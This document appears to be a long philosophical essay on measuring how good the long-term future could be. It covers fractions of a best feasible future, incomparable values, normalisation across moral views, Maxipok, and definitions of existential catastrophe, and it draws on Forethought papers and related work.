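A ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked can be represented by a set of utility functions. X ranks at least as high as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility. If some functions favour X and others favour Y, the two are incomparable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001) that such a set exists whenever a ranking of lotteries satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness and the possible prizes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of prizes does.

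McCarthy and colleagues found that the result depends on the form of the continuity axiom. One version says that if a gamble between X and Y is better than Z however small the chance of X, then Y itself must be at least as good as Z. This version is enough to guarantee a set of value functions when there are finitely many possible futures, but not always when there are infinitely many. If Sandberg and Manheim are right that the matter within reach has only finitely many possible arrangements, this version is enough.

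To see how the repair works, suppose that value depends on two goods, the richness of a culture and the number of happy lives, and that there is no single correct exchange rate between them. Common-sense utopia has 80% of the benchmark's cultural richness but only 0.01% of its happy lives. If richness has weight w and happy lives have weight 1 − w, the utopia's score is

0.8w + 0.0001(1 − w).

If every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, the score is an interval from 0.0001 to 0.8. The utopia is better than any gamble with less than a 0.01% chance of the benchmark, worse than any gamble with more than an 80% chance, and incomparable with those in between.

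The utopia is mostly great if w is above about 0.625 and not otherwise. If no weight is the right one, "common-sense utopia is mostly great" is neither true nor false. Narrowing the range of reasonable weights can settle the question without giving an exact score. For example, if only weights between 0.3 and 0.5 are reasonable, the score is between 24% and 40%, so the utopia is definitely not mostly great.

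An interval contains less information than the set of value functions it is computed from. For example, a future with 81% of the benchmark's richness and 0.02% of its happy lives scores between 0.0002 and 0.81. This interval overlaps almost completely with that of common-sense utopia, but the future is better than common-sense utopia on every admissible weighting because it has more of both goods.

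A gamble can have an exact score even when its outcomes don't. A vast but culturally poor future with 0.01% of the benchmark's richness and 80% of its happy lives has the same interval as common-sense utopia, which has those percentages reversed. A coin toss between the two futures averages 40.005% on both richness and happy lives, so its average score is 0.40005 whatever the weights are. We therefore have to calculate the average separately for each value function before finding the highest and lowest.

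These examples assume one benchmark that is best in both respects. If the goods compete for resources, different value functions may have different best futures. Suppose there are only three feasible futures. One has 100 units of richness and 1 of happy lives, another has 1 and 100, and a compromise has 60 of each. None of them beats another on both goods. If each is scored against the best future for a given weighting, the two specialised futures score between 1% and 100%, depending on the weighting, and the compromise scores between 60% and 100%. So a specialised future can score as low as 1% on an admissible value function even though no other future beats it on both goods, while the compromise is mostly great on every admissible value function.

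### Ratios without a complete ranking

We can also define ratios without gambles. One rod is twice as long as another if it is as long as two copies of the other laid end to end. We might be able to measure value in a similar way if we can combine goods and compare the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the philosopher Erik Carlson showed in 2008 that some views that allow for incomparable items also allow this kind of measurement, so some ratios of value still make sense.

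Suppose one future has 2 units of richness and 1 of happy lives, and another has 4 units of richness and 2 of happy lives. The second is as good as two copies of the first, so it is twice as good, even if neither can be compared with a future that has 1 unit of richness and 3 of happy lives. A future with half as much of every good as the benchmark therefore scores exactly 50%.

But most futures won't contain goods in the same proportions as the benchmark, so we can still only give an interval for them. The method also needs a way to combine futures so that two copies are worth twice as much as one. On the Saturation View, variety is valuable, so a second copy of a world may add much less value than the first.

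### When one good always comes first

A view can rank every pair of futures without giving useful fractions. On some views, one good has lexical priority over another, so any gain in the higher good outweighs any loss of the lower one. The term comes from alphabetical order, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones match.

Suppose wisdom has lexical priority over pleasure. The benchmark has 1 unit of wisdom and 100 of pleasure, and a future F has the same pleasure but no wisdom. If a unit of wisdom were worth M units of pleasure, F would score

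100/(M + 100).

F's score is 10% when M is 900 and about 0.01% when M is a million. Lexical priority is the limit as M grows without bound, where F's score falls to zero. Only the higher good affects the score in that limit, so a future with half the benchmark's wisdom and no pleasure would score 50%.

As with an infinitely good benchmark, no gamble between the benchmark and extinction is exactly as good as F. This violates the version of continuity that McCarthy and colleagues examine. Any ranking that can be represented by a set of value functions must satisfy that version, so replacing one value function with many doesn't help.

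*Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability* (Carlson 2011) develops a theory of measurement that allows infinitely large and infinitely small differences, as well as incomparable objects. If scores can be infinitely small, F could score above zero but below every ordinary fraction, and a future with half of F's pleasure and no wisdom could have half of F's score. Both scores would be far below the threshold for a mostly-great future.

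Lexical priority can also make scores fall without limit. If avoiding extreme suffering takes priority over every good, and the benchmark contains no such suffering, then a single case of it gives an otherwise wonderful future a score below every negative number.

### Averaging across moral views

Someone might believe that the correct moral view puts every future on one scale, but not know which view is correct. They then have several scales and can't tell from the views alone how to combine them.

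Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no limits. On the second, it has both an upper and a lower limit, and on the third, it has only an upper limit.

| Future | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
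| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging each row is the obvious approach. It gives common-sense utopia a score of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, which makes it mostly great.

But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. None of the three implies this, because the unit of each view's scale is arbitrary.

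If we multiply the unbounded view's values by k, the utopia's score on the combined scale becomes

(0.0001k + 1.6)/(k + 2).

This is 53% when k is 1, about 1.6% when k is 100, and about 0.026% when k is 10,000, even though the person's confidence in each view and what the views imply stay the same. If no value of k is correct, the utopia's score can be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.8, the same interval as when richness and happy lives had no exchange rate.

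This mistake is easy to make with the fraction because each view's scores already run from 0 for extinction to 1 for the benchmark. Anyone who averages scores across views is therefore assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that the stakes are equal on every view.

### An astronomical discovery

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the history of cosmology to object to equal stakes. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, the best feasible future was therefore over a billion times better than anyone had supposed.

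Suppose that before this discovery, securing one thriving settlement would have achieved a millionth of the value of the best feasible future on a linear view. Afterwards it would achieve less than 10^-15 of that value, while its score on a view with a low upper limit would hardly change. Someone who averages the scores would therefore give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about that settlement. The linear view counts all attainable value, so it seems absurd that learning how much is attainable should make that view almost irrelevant.

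However, Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a reason why the unbounded view might have little influence in our universe. Before knowing how large the universe is, people with this view would want most of their influence in universes where enormous or even infinite value is attainable. They could offer to give up influence in smaller universes, including ours, in exchange for more influence in larger ones. But this wouldn't justify equal stakes, because the same reasoning implies that discovering a larger universe should increase the view's influence.

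### What should the views agree on?

A normalisation is a method for putting different moral views on a common scale. Range normalisation makes the distance from the worst outcome to the best the same on every view. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that range normalisation gives some views far too much influence.

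In one example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a utilitarian view that bounds value at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation treats lying on the absolutist view as being as bad as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony on the utilitarian view. Weighted by 1%, this is still as bad as a hundred million such lives, so range normalisation implies that Sophie shouldn't lie.

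Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer to equalise the variance across views, which measures how widely each view's values are spread around their average. Suppose one view puts half of all options at 0 and half at 1, while another puts 98% at 0.5, 1% at 0 and 1% at 1. Their standard deviations, the square roots of their variances, are 0.5 and about 0.07, so equalising the variance makes the second view's full range about seven times as large as the first's. A view that divides everything into permissible and forbidden therefore no longer dominates just because it puts most options at one end of its scale or the other.

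They defend this method with a principle of "equal say": views that a person is equally confident in should have equal influence on that person's decisions. They make the principle precise in two ways and show that variance normalisation follows from reasonable axioms in each case. An obvious objection is that we can't be unfair to theories as we can to people, and more may be at stake according to some theories than others. The coauthors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another participant in the search for a principled normalisation, concludes that the search failed in a certain sense.

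Another approach is to find something that seems to have the same value on two views. In the three-view example, suffering counts without limit on both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it is equally bad on both. The distance from zero to the upper limit seems to be the same on the two bounded views. Together, these two judgments put all three views on one scale. The worst future is −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit, so the unbounded view's values should be multiplied by 10,000 to make it −10,000 there too.

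Such pairwise judgments may produce conflicting scales, because two views can seem to agree in several places. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of average and total utilitarianism. If we assume they agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism will dominate in a world of eight billion, because making everyone one unit happier adds 1 to the average and eight billion to the total. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism will dominate in the world of eight billion.

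Moorhouse and MacAskill test the methods on a choice between two options. The safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

If we count eutopia as the best feasible future and the dystopia as the worst, the unbounded view favours the upside-focused option, by 0.60 to 0.05. The view with both limits favours safety, by 0.77 to 0.60. So does the view with only an upper limit, but by 0.77 to −999.3, because a 10% chance of −10,000 costs 1,000. Here are the combined scores, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 in every row:

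| What the views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Variance, all four futures equally likely | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Variance, worst future very unlikely | 0.19 | 0.22 | −6.9 |
| Pairwise judgments | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With extinction-to-best scaling, the upside-focused option is catastrophic, because one view's −10,000 outweighs everything else. Range normalisation shrinks that number until it hardly matters, so that option ranks higher. With pairwise judgments, the upside-focused option is about ten times as good as the safe one.

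The result of variance normalisation depends on how likely each future is. The table's last variance row gives the best future a 1% chance, common-sense utopia 79%, the worst future one in a million, and extinction the rest. The worst future still accounts for nearly all the variance of the view with only an upper limit, but that view's standard deviation is about 10, compared with about 4,330 when all four futures are equally likely. Dividing by 10 puts the worst future about 1,000 units below extinction instead of about two, which is why the upside-focused option scores so badly. With Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, the two options score almost equally, with safety slightly ahead.

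Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord calculate the variance from a person's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. New evidence about the size of the universe therefore doesn't change the scale, but the prior still has to cover how large the universe might be. If value on the unbounded view has a heavy tail that follows a power law with an index of 2 or less and no ceiling, its variance is infinite, and no positive rescaling can make it equal to the finite variance of a bounded view. Scaling the unbounded view by zero would make its variance finite but leave it with no weight. A ceiling also makes the variance finite, but the weight then depends on the ceiling. With an index of 1.5, raising an already high ceiling by a factor of a billion divides the view's weight by about 180.

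Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that uncertainty between the bounded and unbounded views favours fussiness, at least when all the options are better than extinction. This is because, on the methods of comparison they find most plausible, the distance from extinction to the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. If no method is correct, though, the safety-focused and upside-focused options may be incomparable, since each is better on some admissible scalings.

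### A ladder of extreme hypotheses

Normalisation also matters to someone who is sure that value is unbounded but doesn't know how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers hypotheses on which the best use is 10, 1,000, 100,000 or 10 billion times as good as the average of the bottom 90% of uses.

Suppose we assume that an ordinary use has the same value on every hypothesis, and that each hypothesis makes the best use a hundred times better than the one before but is only a tenth as likely. Multiplying the value of the best use by its probability gives the following contributions to the average:

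| Value of the best use (ordinary use = 1) | Probability of the hypothesis | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 million | 0.09% | 9,000 |

Each row adds ten times as much to the average value of the best use as the row before, so the average is infinite if the series never ends. This is the St Petersburg game again, with moral hypotheses instead of coin tosses. The chance that the best use is worth more than v falls roughly as v^(−1/2), the same heavy tail as in Wilkinson's model of settlements.

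The contributions stop growing only if each hypothesis is at least a hundred times less likely than the one before. Forethought doubts that anyone can reasonably be so confident, given how little we know about the best uses of resources. It concludes that normalisations under which the contributions keep growing give too much weight to hypotheses about extreme upside.

The problem disappears if we instead give the best use a value of 1 on every hypothesis. An ordinary use is then worth 0.1 on the first hypothesis, 0.001 on the next and so on, and its average is about 0.09, or 9% of the best. It scored 0% when we fixed its value at 1 and the best use averaged infinity. The probabilities and the ratios within each hypothesis are the same in both cases.

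Forethought includes variance normalisation among the methods that lead to this problem, although "No Easy Eutopia" treats variance as one of the more plausible approaches. Whether the warning applies depends on how rare the best use is. Suppose the best use has a 1% chance on every hypothesis, and every other use is ordinary. If we divide each use's value by the standard deviation, the best use is worth about 11 when it is ten times as good as an ordinary one, and about 10 when it is a thousand or a billion times as good. Making the best use better increases the standard deviation almost in proportion, so the contributions don't grow.

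They can grow if more extreme hypotheses also make the best use rarer. If the best use has a one-in-a-million chance, it is worth about 1,000 standard deviations instead of 10. If each hypothesis is a tenth as likely as the one before and makes the best use at least a hundred times rarer, the average is infinite. This is plausible because the most valuable arrangement of matter may also be one that hardly anybody would think of making.

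Physical limits may stop the series, but the average then depends mostly on where it stops. With the value of an ordinary use fixed at 1 and the probabilities in the table, the first ten hypotheses give the best use an average value of about ten billion. The tenth hypothesis contributes 90% of that average, although its probability is about one in a billion. Adding an eleventh would make the average ten times larger and an ordinary use's score ten times smaller.

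## Does the choice of measure change what one should do?

A higher benchmark lowers every score, but it needn't change anyone's decision. If the best feasible future turns out to be ten times as good as people thought, and nothing else about their options changes, their options' expected scores all fall by a factor of ten and stay in the same order.

### When the benchmark cancels out

Suppose an option leads to future F₁ with probability p₁, to F₂ with probability p₂, and so on. As before, E is extinction and B is the benchmark. The option's expected fraction is the average score of those futures:

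p₁ × (v(F₁) − v(E)) / (v(B) − v(E)) + p₂ × (v(F₂) − v(E)) / (v(B) − v(E)) + …

The probabilities add up to 1, so this simplifies to

(the option's expected value − v(E)) / (v(B) − v(E)).

An option's expected fraction is therefore its expected value minus v(E), divided by v(B) − v(E). Both v(E) and v(B) − v(E) are the same for every option, and v(B) − v(E) is positive if the benchmark is better than extinction. So the option with the highest expected value also has the highest expected fraction.

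For example, suppose extinction is worth 200 and two options have expected values of 300 and 250. They score 12.5% and 6.25% against a benchmark of 1,000, and 1.25% and 0.625% against a benchmark of 8,200. Either way, the first option improves on extinction by twice as much as the second.

Someone who wants to maximise expected value therefore doesn't need to know whether the benchmark is the 99.9th or the 99.99th percentile. But the proof assumes that the expected values exist, that the benchmark is the same for every option and in every outcome, and that we are averaging scores.

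### Aiming for a threshold

People often ask about the chance of a mostly-great future instead of the expected score. Suppose one option guarantees a future that scores 0.49, and another gives a 10% chance of a future that scores 0.5, with extinction otherwise. Someone who maximises the chance of a mostly-great future will choose the second option, because the first has no chance of one. But the expected score is 0.49 for the first option and 0.05 for the second.

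The choice depends on the benchmark here too. If the benchmark were 2% lower, the first future would score exactly 0.5, so the first option would guarantee a mostly-great future. The same person would then choose it, although neither option has changed. When value is heavy-tailed, using a slightly different percentile can move the benchmark by far more than 2%.

For Moorhouse, asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for maximising expected value, not an alternative to it. The rule works well if great futures all have similar scores and other futures are worth almost nothing. It fails in the example because a future that scores 0.49 is nearly as good as one that scores 0.5.

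### When the benchmark itself is uncertain

Suppose a linear view is correct, but we don't know whether spacecraft will ever travel at nearly the speed of light or only at a tenth of it. The faster ships could reach about a thousand times as much matter. Call the greatest attainable value 1 if ships are slow and 1,000 if they are fast, and suppose the two cases are equally likely. Two policies then achieve the following shares of whatever is attainable:

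| | Share if the ceiling is 1 | Share if the ceiling is 1,000 | Expected fraction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 90% | 10% | 50% | about 50 |
| Second policy | 10% | 20% | 15% | about 100 |

The first policy has the higher expected fraction, but the second has about twice the expected value. The first policy produces 0.8 units more than the second if ships are slow and 100 units less if they are fast. Dividing by the ceiling before averaging makes each unit count a thousand times as much if ships are slow as it does if they are fast.

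On a linear view, a happy life is worth as much whether ships are fast or slow, so the second policy is better. We can avoid the mistake by using one benchmark for both cases. If we divide the expected values by the average ceiling of 500.5, the policies score about 10% and 20%, which ranks them correctly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's benchmark can lead to this mistake. It is defined by the probabilities of an imaginary observer, who would presumably know how fast spacecraft can go. Because we don't know that, we don't know which benchmark applies. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, Forethought, 2025) instead defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of your own probability distribution. That gives you a single benchmark for making decisions, although it may change as you learn more.

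An action may change the benchmark as well as the expected value. Suppose a permanent treaty bars humanity from most of the galaxies it could have settled. The value of the best feasible future falls from 100 to 10, and the expected value falls from 10 to 5. If we recalculate the benchmark, the expected score rises from 10% to 50%, although the treaty has destroyed half the expected value. MacAskill and Trammell mention this problem in a footnote and avoid it by keeping the original benchmark.

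If the ceilings differ because moral views disagree, rather than because we don't know the facts, we can't just switch to expected value. The views may have no common unit for calculating it.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell use the fraction to compare work on two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to lock in a future of almost no value, one that scores within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Flourishing, or F, is the expected score of the future if humanity avoids such a lock-in.

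The expected score of the future is then

S × F + (1 − S) × (almost nothing), or roughly S × F.

Strictly, the definition of F also includes the assumption that humanity avoids such catastrophes in later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell treat the chance of this as the same for every option, so it cancels out, as a fixed benchmark does.

If we removed all the risk of failing to survive, S would rise to 1 and the expected score would increase by (1 − S)F. If we instead made every surviving future as good as the benchmark, F would rise to 1 and the expected score would increase by S(1 − F). So the ratio of the second gain to the first, which measures the relative scale of the two problems, is

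S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F).

With an 80% chance of survival (S) and an expected score of 10% (F), the ratio is 0.72/0.02, or 36. It is the same if we remove only 1% of each shortfall. If we instead add one percentage point to S, the gain is F percentage points, while adding one to F gains S percentage points, so the ratio is S/F, or 8.

Both ratios are above 1 whenever S is greater than F. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill noted that if F is 10%, Flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk of an existential catastrophe this century is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

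MacAskill and Trammell consider ratios from 1.9 (S = 0.65, F = 0.5) to 9,801 (S = 0.99, F = 0.01). Allowing for their uncertainty, they put the ratio at roughly 100.

### A larger problem in the same world

Now suppose we make the benchmark ten times as good but leave everything else unchanged. F falls from 10% to 1%, and the ratio becomes

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.01) = 396.

Flourishing now looks like a problem 396 times as large as Surviving instead of 36 times, although humanity's prospects are the same.

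The ratio has changed because it compares the gains from solving each problem completely, and solving Flourishing completely now means reaching a better future. Suppose a surviving future is worth 10 units on average. With a benchmark of 100, the shortfall is 90 units. With a benchmark of 1,000, it is 990 units, which is 11 times as large.

A project that would make surviving futures 0.9 units better has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72 units. Cutting the risk of non-survival from 20% to 19.8% is worth 0.002 × 10, or 0.02 units. The project is therefore 36 times as valuable as the cut in risk with either benchmark.

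But the project removes 1% of the shortfall with the first benchmark and only about 0.09% with the second. So if the scale of the problem rises by a factor of 11, our estimate of its tractability (the share of the problem that a given increase in effort would solve) must fall by a factor of 11. Anyone who raises the benchmark without lowering that estimate will overvalue the project.

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel. That leaves the factor of about 100 for scale, which depends on the benchmark. They regard tractability as the least certain part of the argument and claim only that the two problems have at least comparable priority.

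They also argue that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, a problem ten times less tractable than a typical one would need about a thousand times the resources for 10% progress. They conclude that problems that seem at all tractable often fall within about two orders of magnitude of one another. But this can't be true for every choice of benchmark. If waiting for the universe to cool multiplied the greatest attainable value by a trillion, a given project would close about a trillionth as large a fraction of the shortfall as before. We would have to estimate the project's effect on the future directly rather than assume that its tractability was within the usual range.

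Most of the evidence cited about tractability doesn't depend on the benchmark. The US government's usual figures for the value of a statistical life imply that Americans would together pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying. There is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well, so work on this is more neglected, but it may also be harder to persuade people to support it. But research on AI takeover and engineered pathogens seemed very intractable a decade ago, and many organisations now work on these problems.

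### Which futures count as survival?

Raising the benchmark can also lower S, because more futures then score within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose half of the surviving futures score 0.5% and the other half score 19.5%, so that F is 10%. Against a benchmark ten times as good, the first half score only 0.05% and no longer count as survival. S falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and F becomes 1.95%. The ratio is then about 34, slightly below the original 36, rather than 396.

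Raising the benchmark can therefore move the same work from one category to the other. On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores so low that settling into it permanently would count as failing to survive. MacAskill and Trammell couldn't find a better division, but they concede that their category is sometimes unintuitive, since some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive while others only reduce the value of survival.

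A world saved from catastrophe may also be worse than a typical one. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world scores 19% if it survives and has a 2% risk of catastrophe. A badly run world scores 1% if it survives and has a 38% risk. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that our world is badly run is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. Our world's expected score is then only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% we get by weighting the two kinds of world equally.

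(F is the average over worlds that survive, and more of those are well run. In this example it is actually 12%, so the difference is slightly larger.)

The worlds most in need of saving may also be the most valuable. If algorithms can become far more efficient, dangerous AI may arrive faster, but each unit of computation may also produce more value. MacAskill and Trammell think the first argument is probably stronger. Scoring each world against its own maximum would miss the extra value in worlds with better algorithms.

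### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By existential catastrophe he means that intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or permanently loses most of its potential to develop in desirable ways.

Maxipok uses a threshold, so it can fail in the same way as maximising the chance of a mostly-great future. It gives nearly the right answer if every future that avoids catastrophe has about the same value, H, and every other future is worth about zero. The expected value is then roughly the chance of an OK outcome times H. If we can't change H, we can increase expected value only by raising that chance, which is what Maxipok recommends.

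*Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls this premise Dichotomy. It is the claim that, whatever we do, the value of possible futures is very strongly concentrated in two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if likely futures varied continuously in value.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value if humanity avoids it. They compare the action, x, with a baseline, b, in which we waste our time or money:

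change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok considers only the first.

Suppose terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But the government would lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If K is 1 without the government, creating it has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, but under Maxipok one should still create it.

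The value of the best attainable future doesn't matter in this example. The government lowers expected value by about 4% whether surviving futures score 90% or a billionth of a percent. This assumes the loss is permanent. If freedom returned after a thousand years and civilisation lasted another billion years, the damage would be tiny compared with that from a 1% risk of extinction.

Some people think that the effects of nearly everything except extinction will fade in this way. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could preserve and enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can make exact copies of themselves and check that their goals haven't changed. The first groups to settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them indefinitely. And if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to prevent extinction, a narrower rule than Maxipok.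 That rule would not prioritise preventing an AI takeover, since a civilisation run by AI would still have originated with humans.

### Are futures nearly worthless or nearly best?

One argument for Dichotomy is that any sufficiently good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Civilisations might either get onto this path or drift towards worthlessness, just as a passing object either goes into orbit around a planet or escapes.

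This could happen because people run out of ways to spend money on themselves. Suppose each person's satisfaction is the sum of a selfish part, which levels off as they get richer, and a moral part, which grows in proportion to what they spend on it. A rich enough person will then spend nearly all additional wealth on moral aims, even if they care only slightly about those aims.

People may spend their wealth on the wrong moral aims. Some selfish desires may also be impossible to satisfy for everyone. If many people each want to be the richest person in the world, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. An immortal dictator could understand what is valuable and not care, or deliberately avoid arguments that might change their mind.

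Bounded value could also support Dichotomy, but not reliably, since the worst futures may be much worse than extinction. The same is true of extremely valuable uses of resources, since different groups may divide the resources. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, replies that dividing resources could make surviving futures more alike. If a vast number of independent groups each get a share, good and bad uses will average out and total value will hardly vary between those futures. It would then be hard to improve the future except by making sure that humanity survives until the division. But with only three groups, or a thousand that share an ideology, total value could still vary a lot.

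MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be uncertain about the shape of the distribution. If we give some credence to a distribution with two clusters and some to one that is spread out, the combined distribution has substantial probability in the middle. But if much more value is at stake when Dichotomy is true, the two clusters could still account for nearly all the expected value.

Cotton-Barratt objected in comments on *Against Maxipok* that Maxipok is a heuristic, which can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people could use. Bostrom describes it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue against a much stronger claim, that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle. One case where Maxipok fails doesn't show that people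 should stop using it, unless there is a better alternative.

He also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which something that locks in and predictably moves civilisation away from the best outcomes usually leaves the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. Most such events would then be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would usually mean preventing them. The world government that reduces the future's value by 5% would be an exception.

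Another commenter points out that rival governments might agree not to end the world even if they can't agree on which values or institutions should last. This practical advantage of Maxipok doesn't depend on how value is distributed.

### What does an existential catastrophe destroy?

Maxipok requires a definition of existential catastrophe, and that definition need not mention the best future. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and makes rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. The eruption causes extinction, but the regime has already done most of the damage.

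Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe because it permanently destroys humanity's potential. But if people have a slight chance of escaping, the takeover still seems to be exactly the kind of event we should try to prevent, even though the loss won't be permanent if they do escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

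Greaves makes this more precise by measuring the loss against what immediate, painless extinction would destroy:

(expected value before − expected value after) / (expected value before − value of immediate extinction).

An event is an existential catastrophe if this exceeds some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, or perhaps 50%, and thinks the vagueness is appropriate because the concept is vague.

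Suppose the best feasible future has a value of 100, the expected future 10 and extinction 0. A takeover that lowers the expected value from 10 to 0.1 causes a loss equal to 9.9% of the best feasible future's value, but 99% of the original expected value. If the best feasible future had a value of 1,000 instead, the first figure would fall to 0.99% and the second would stay the same.

Defining a catastrophe by lost potential is harder. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, perhaps nothing ever reduces it. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. Her more realistic example is a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The dictatorship leaves the best possible future as good as before but makes it much less likely.

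Using a high percentile instead of the maximum only partly solves this. Suppose dictatorship is worth about zero and an overthrow restores the original range of possibilities, so that the new 99.99th percentile is the old 99th. If value is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the 99.99th percentile falls from 13.7 to 12.3, a loss of only 10%. If value follows a power law with a tail index of 2, that percentile falls from 100 to 10, a loss of 90%. In both cases, expected value falls by 99%.

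Greaves also considers defining potential as the expected value if humanity follows the best possible policy. But this definition leaves out some of the scenarios that worry people most, in which humanity doesn't follow anything like the best policy. She concludes that a sensible definition of potential leads back to expected value.

Using expected value creates a problem because it depends on evidence. Suppose a dictatorship is permanent, but most people think it has a 90% chance of falling. If they discover the truth, their expected value for the future drops sharply, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe even though it did no damage. Greaves would avoid this by asking what an event causes rather than what we learn from it. The discovery doesn't cause the regime to last, so by this test it isn't a catastrophe.

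A heavy tail can also give strange results. Suppose a surviving future will almost certainly be worth 10, but has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 100 million. That chance adds about 100 to the expected value, for a total of 110. An event that eliminates it destroys 91% of the expected value, and so counts as an existential catastrophe by Greaves's 90% standard. Yet in all but one case in a million, the future would have gone the same way without the event. Someone who maximises expected value should try very hard to prevent it. If the expected value is infinite, the fraction is undefined.

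Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define an existential eucatastrophe, the opposite of an existential catastrophe, as an event after which expected value is much higher than before. The origin of life may have been one. They call the chance of such an event an existential hope. If we measured losses against the best possible future, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe would count as a catastrophe. For example, if the expected value were 10 and the best possible value were 100, a future that went exactly as expected would count as a 90% loss.

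### Comparing the measures

The fraction of the best is only one way to describe how well the future goes. Here are some alternatives, starting with two choices of benchmark for the fraction itself:

| Measure | What it requires | Effect of a heavier tail | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of an upper percentile | A value function and a probability distribution | The benchmark stays finite but depends more on the percentile | How good the futures above the percentile are |
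| Fraction of the upper tail's average | The same, and a finite average for the tail | The benchmark depends on ever rarer futures and may become infinite | How few futures determine the benchmark |
| Loss of expected value | A finite expected value above that of extinction | Losing one long shot can count as a catastrophe | How far expectations already fall short of the best |
| Loss of potential | A way to decide which futures are still possible | One very unlikely future can determine the result | Changes in how likely the good futures are |
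| Multiples of a fixed unit, such as a century of today's world | A unit that is better than extinction | Individual scores stay the same, but their average may become infinite | How much better things could have been |
| Percentile rank | A complete ranking and a probability distribution | None, if the ranking stays the same | How much better one future is than another |
| Logarithmic scale | A value function and positive values | Extreme scores move much closer together | How much value the last few steps contain |

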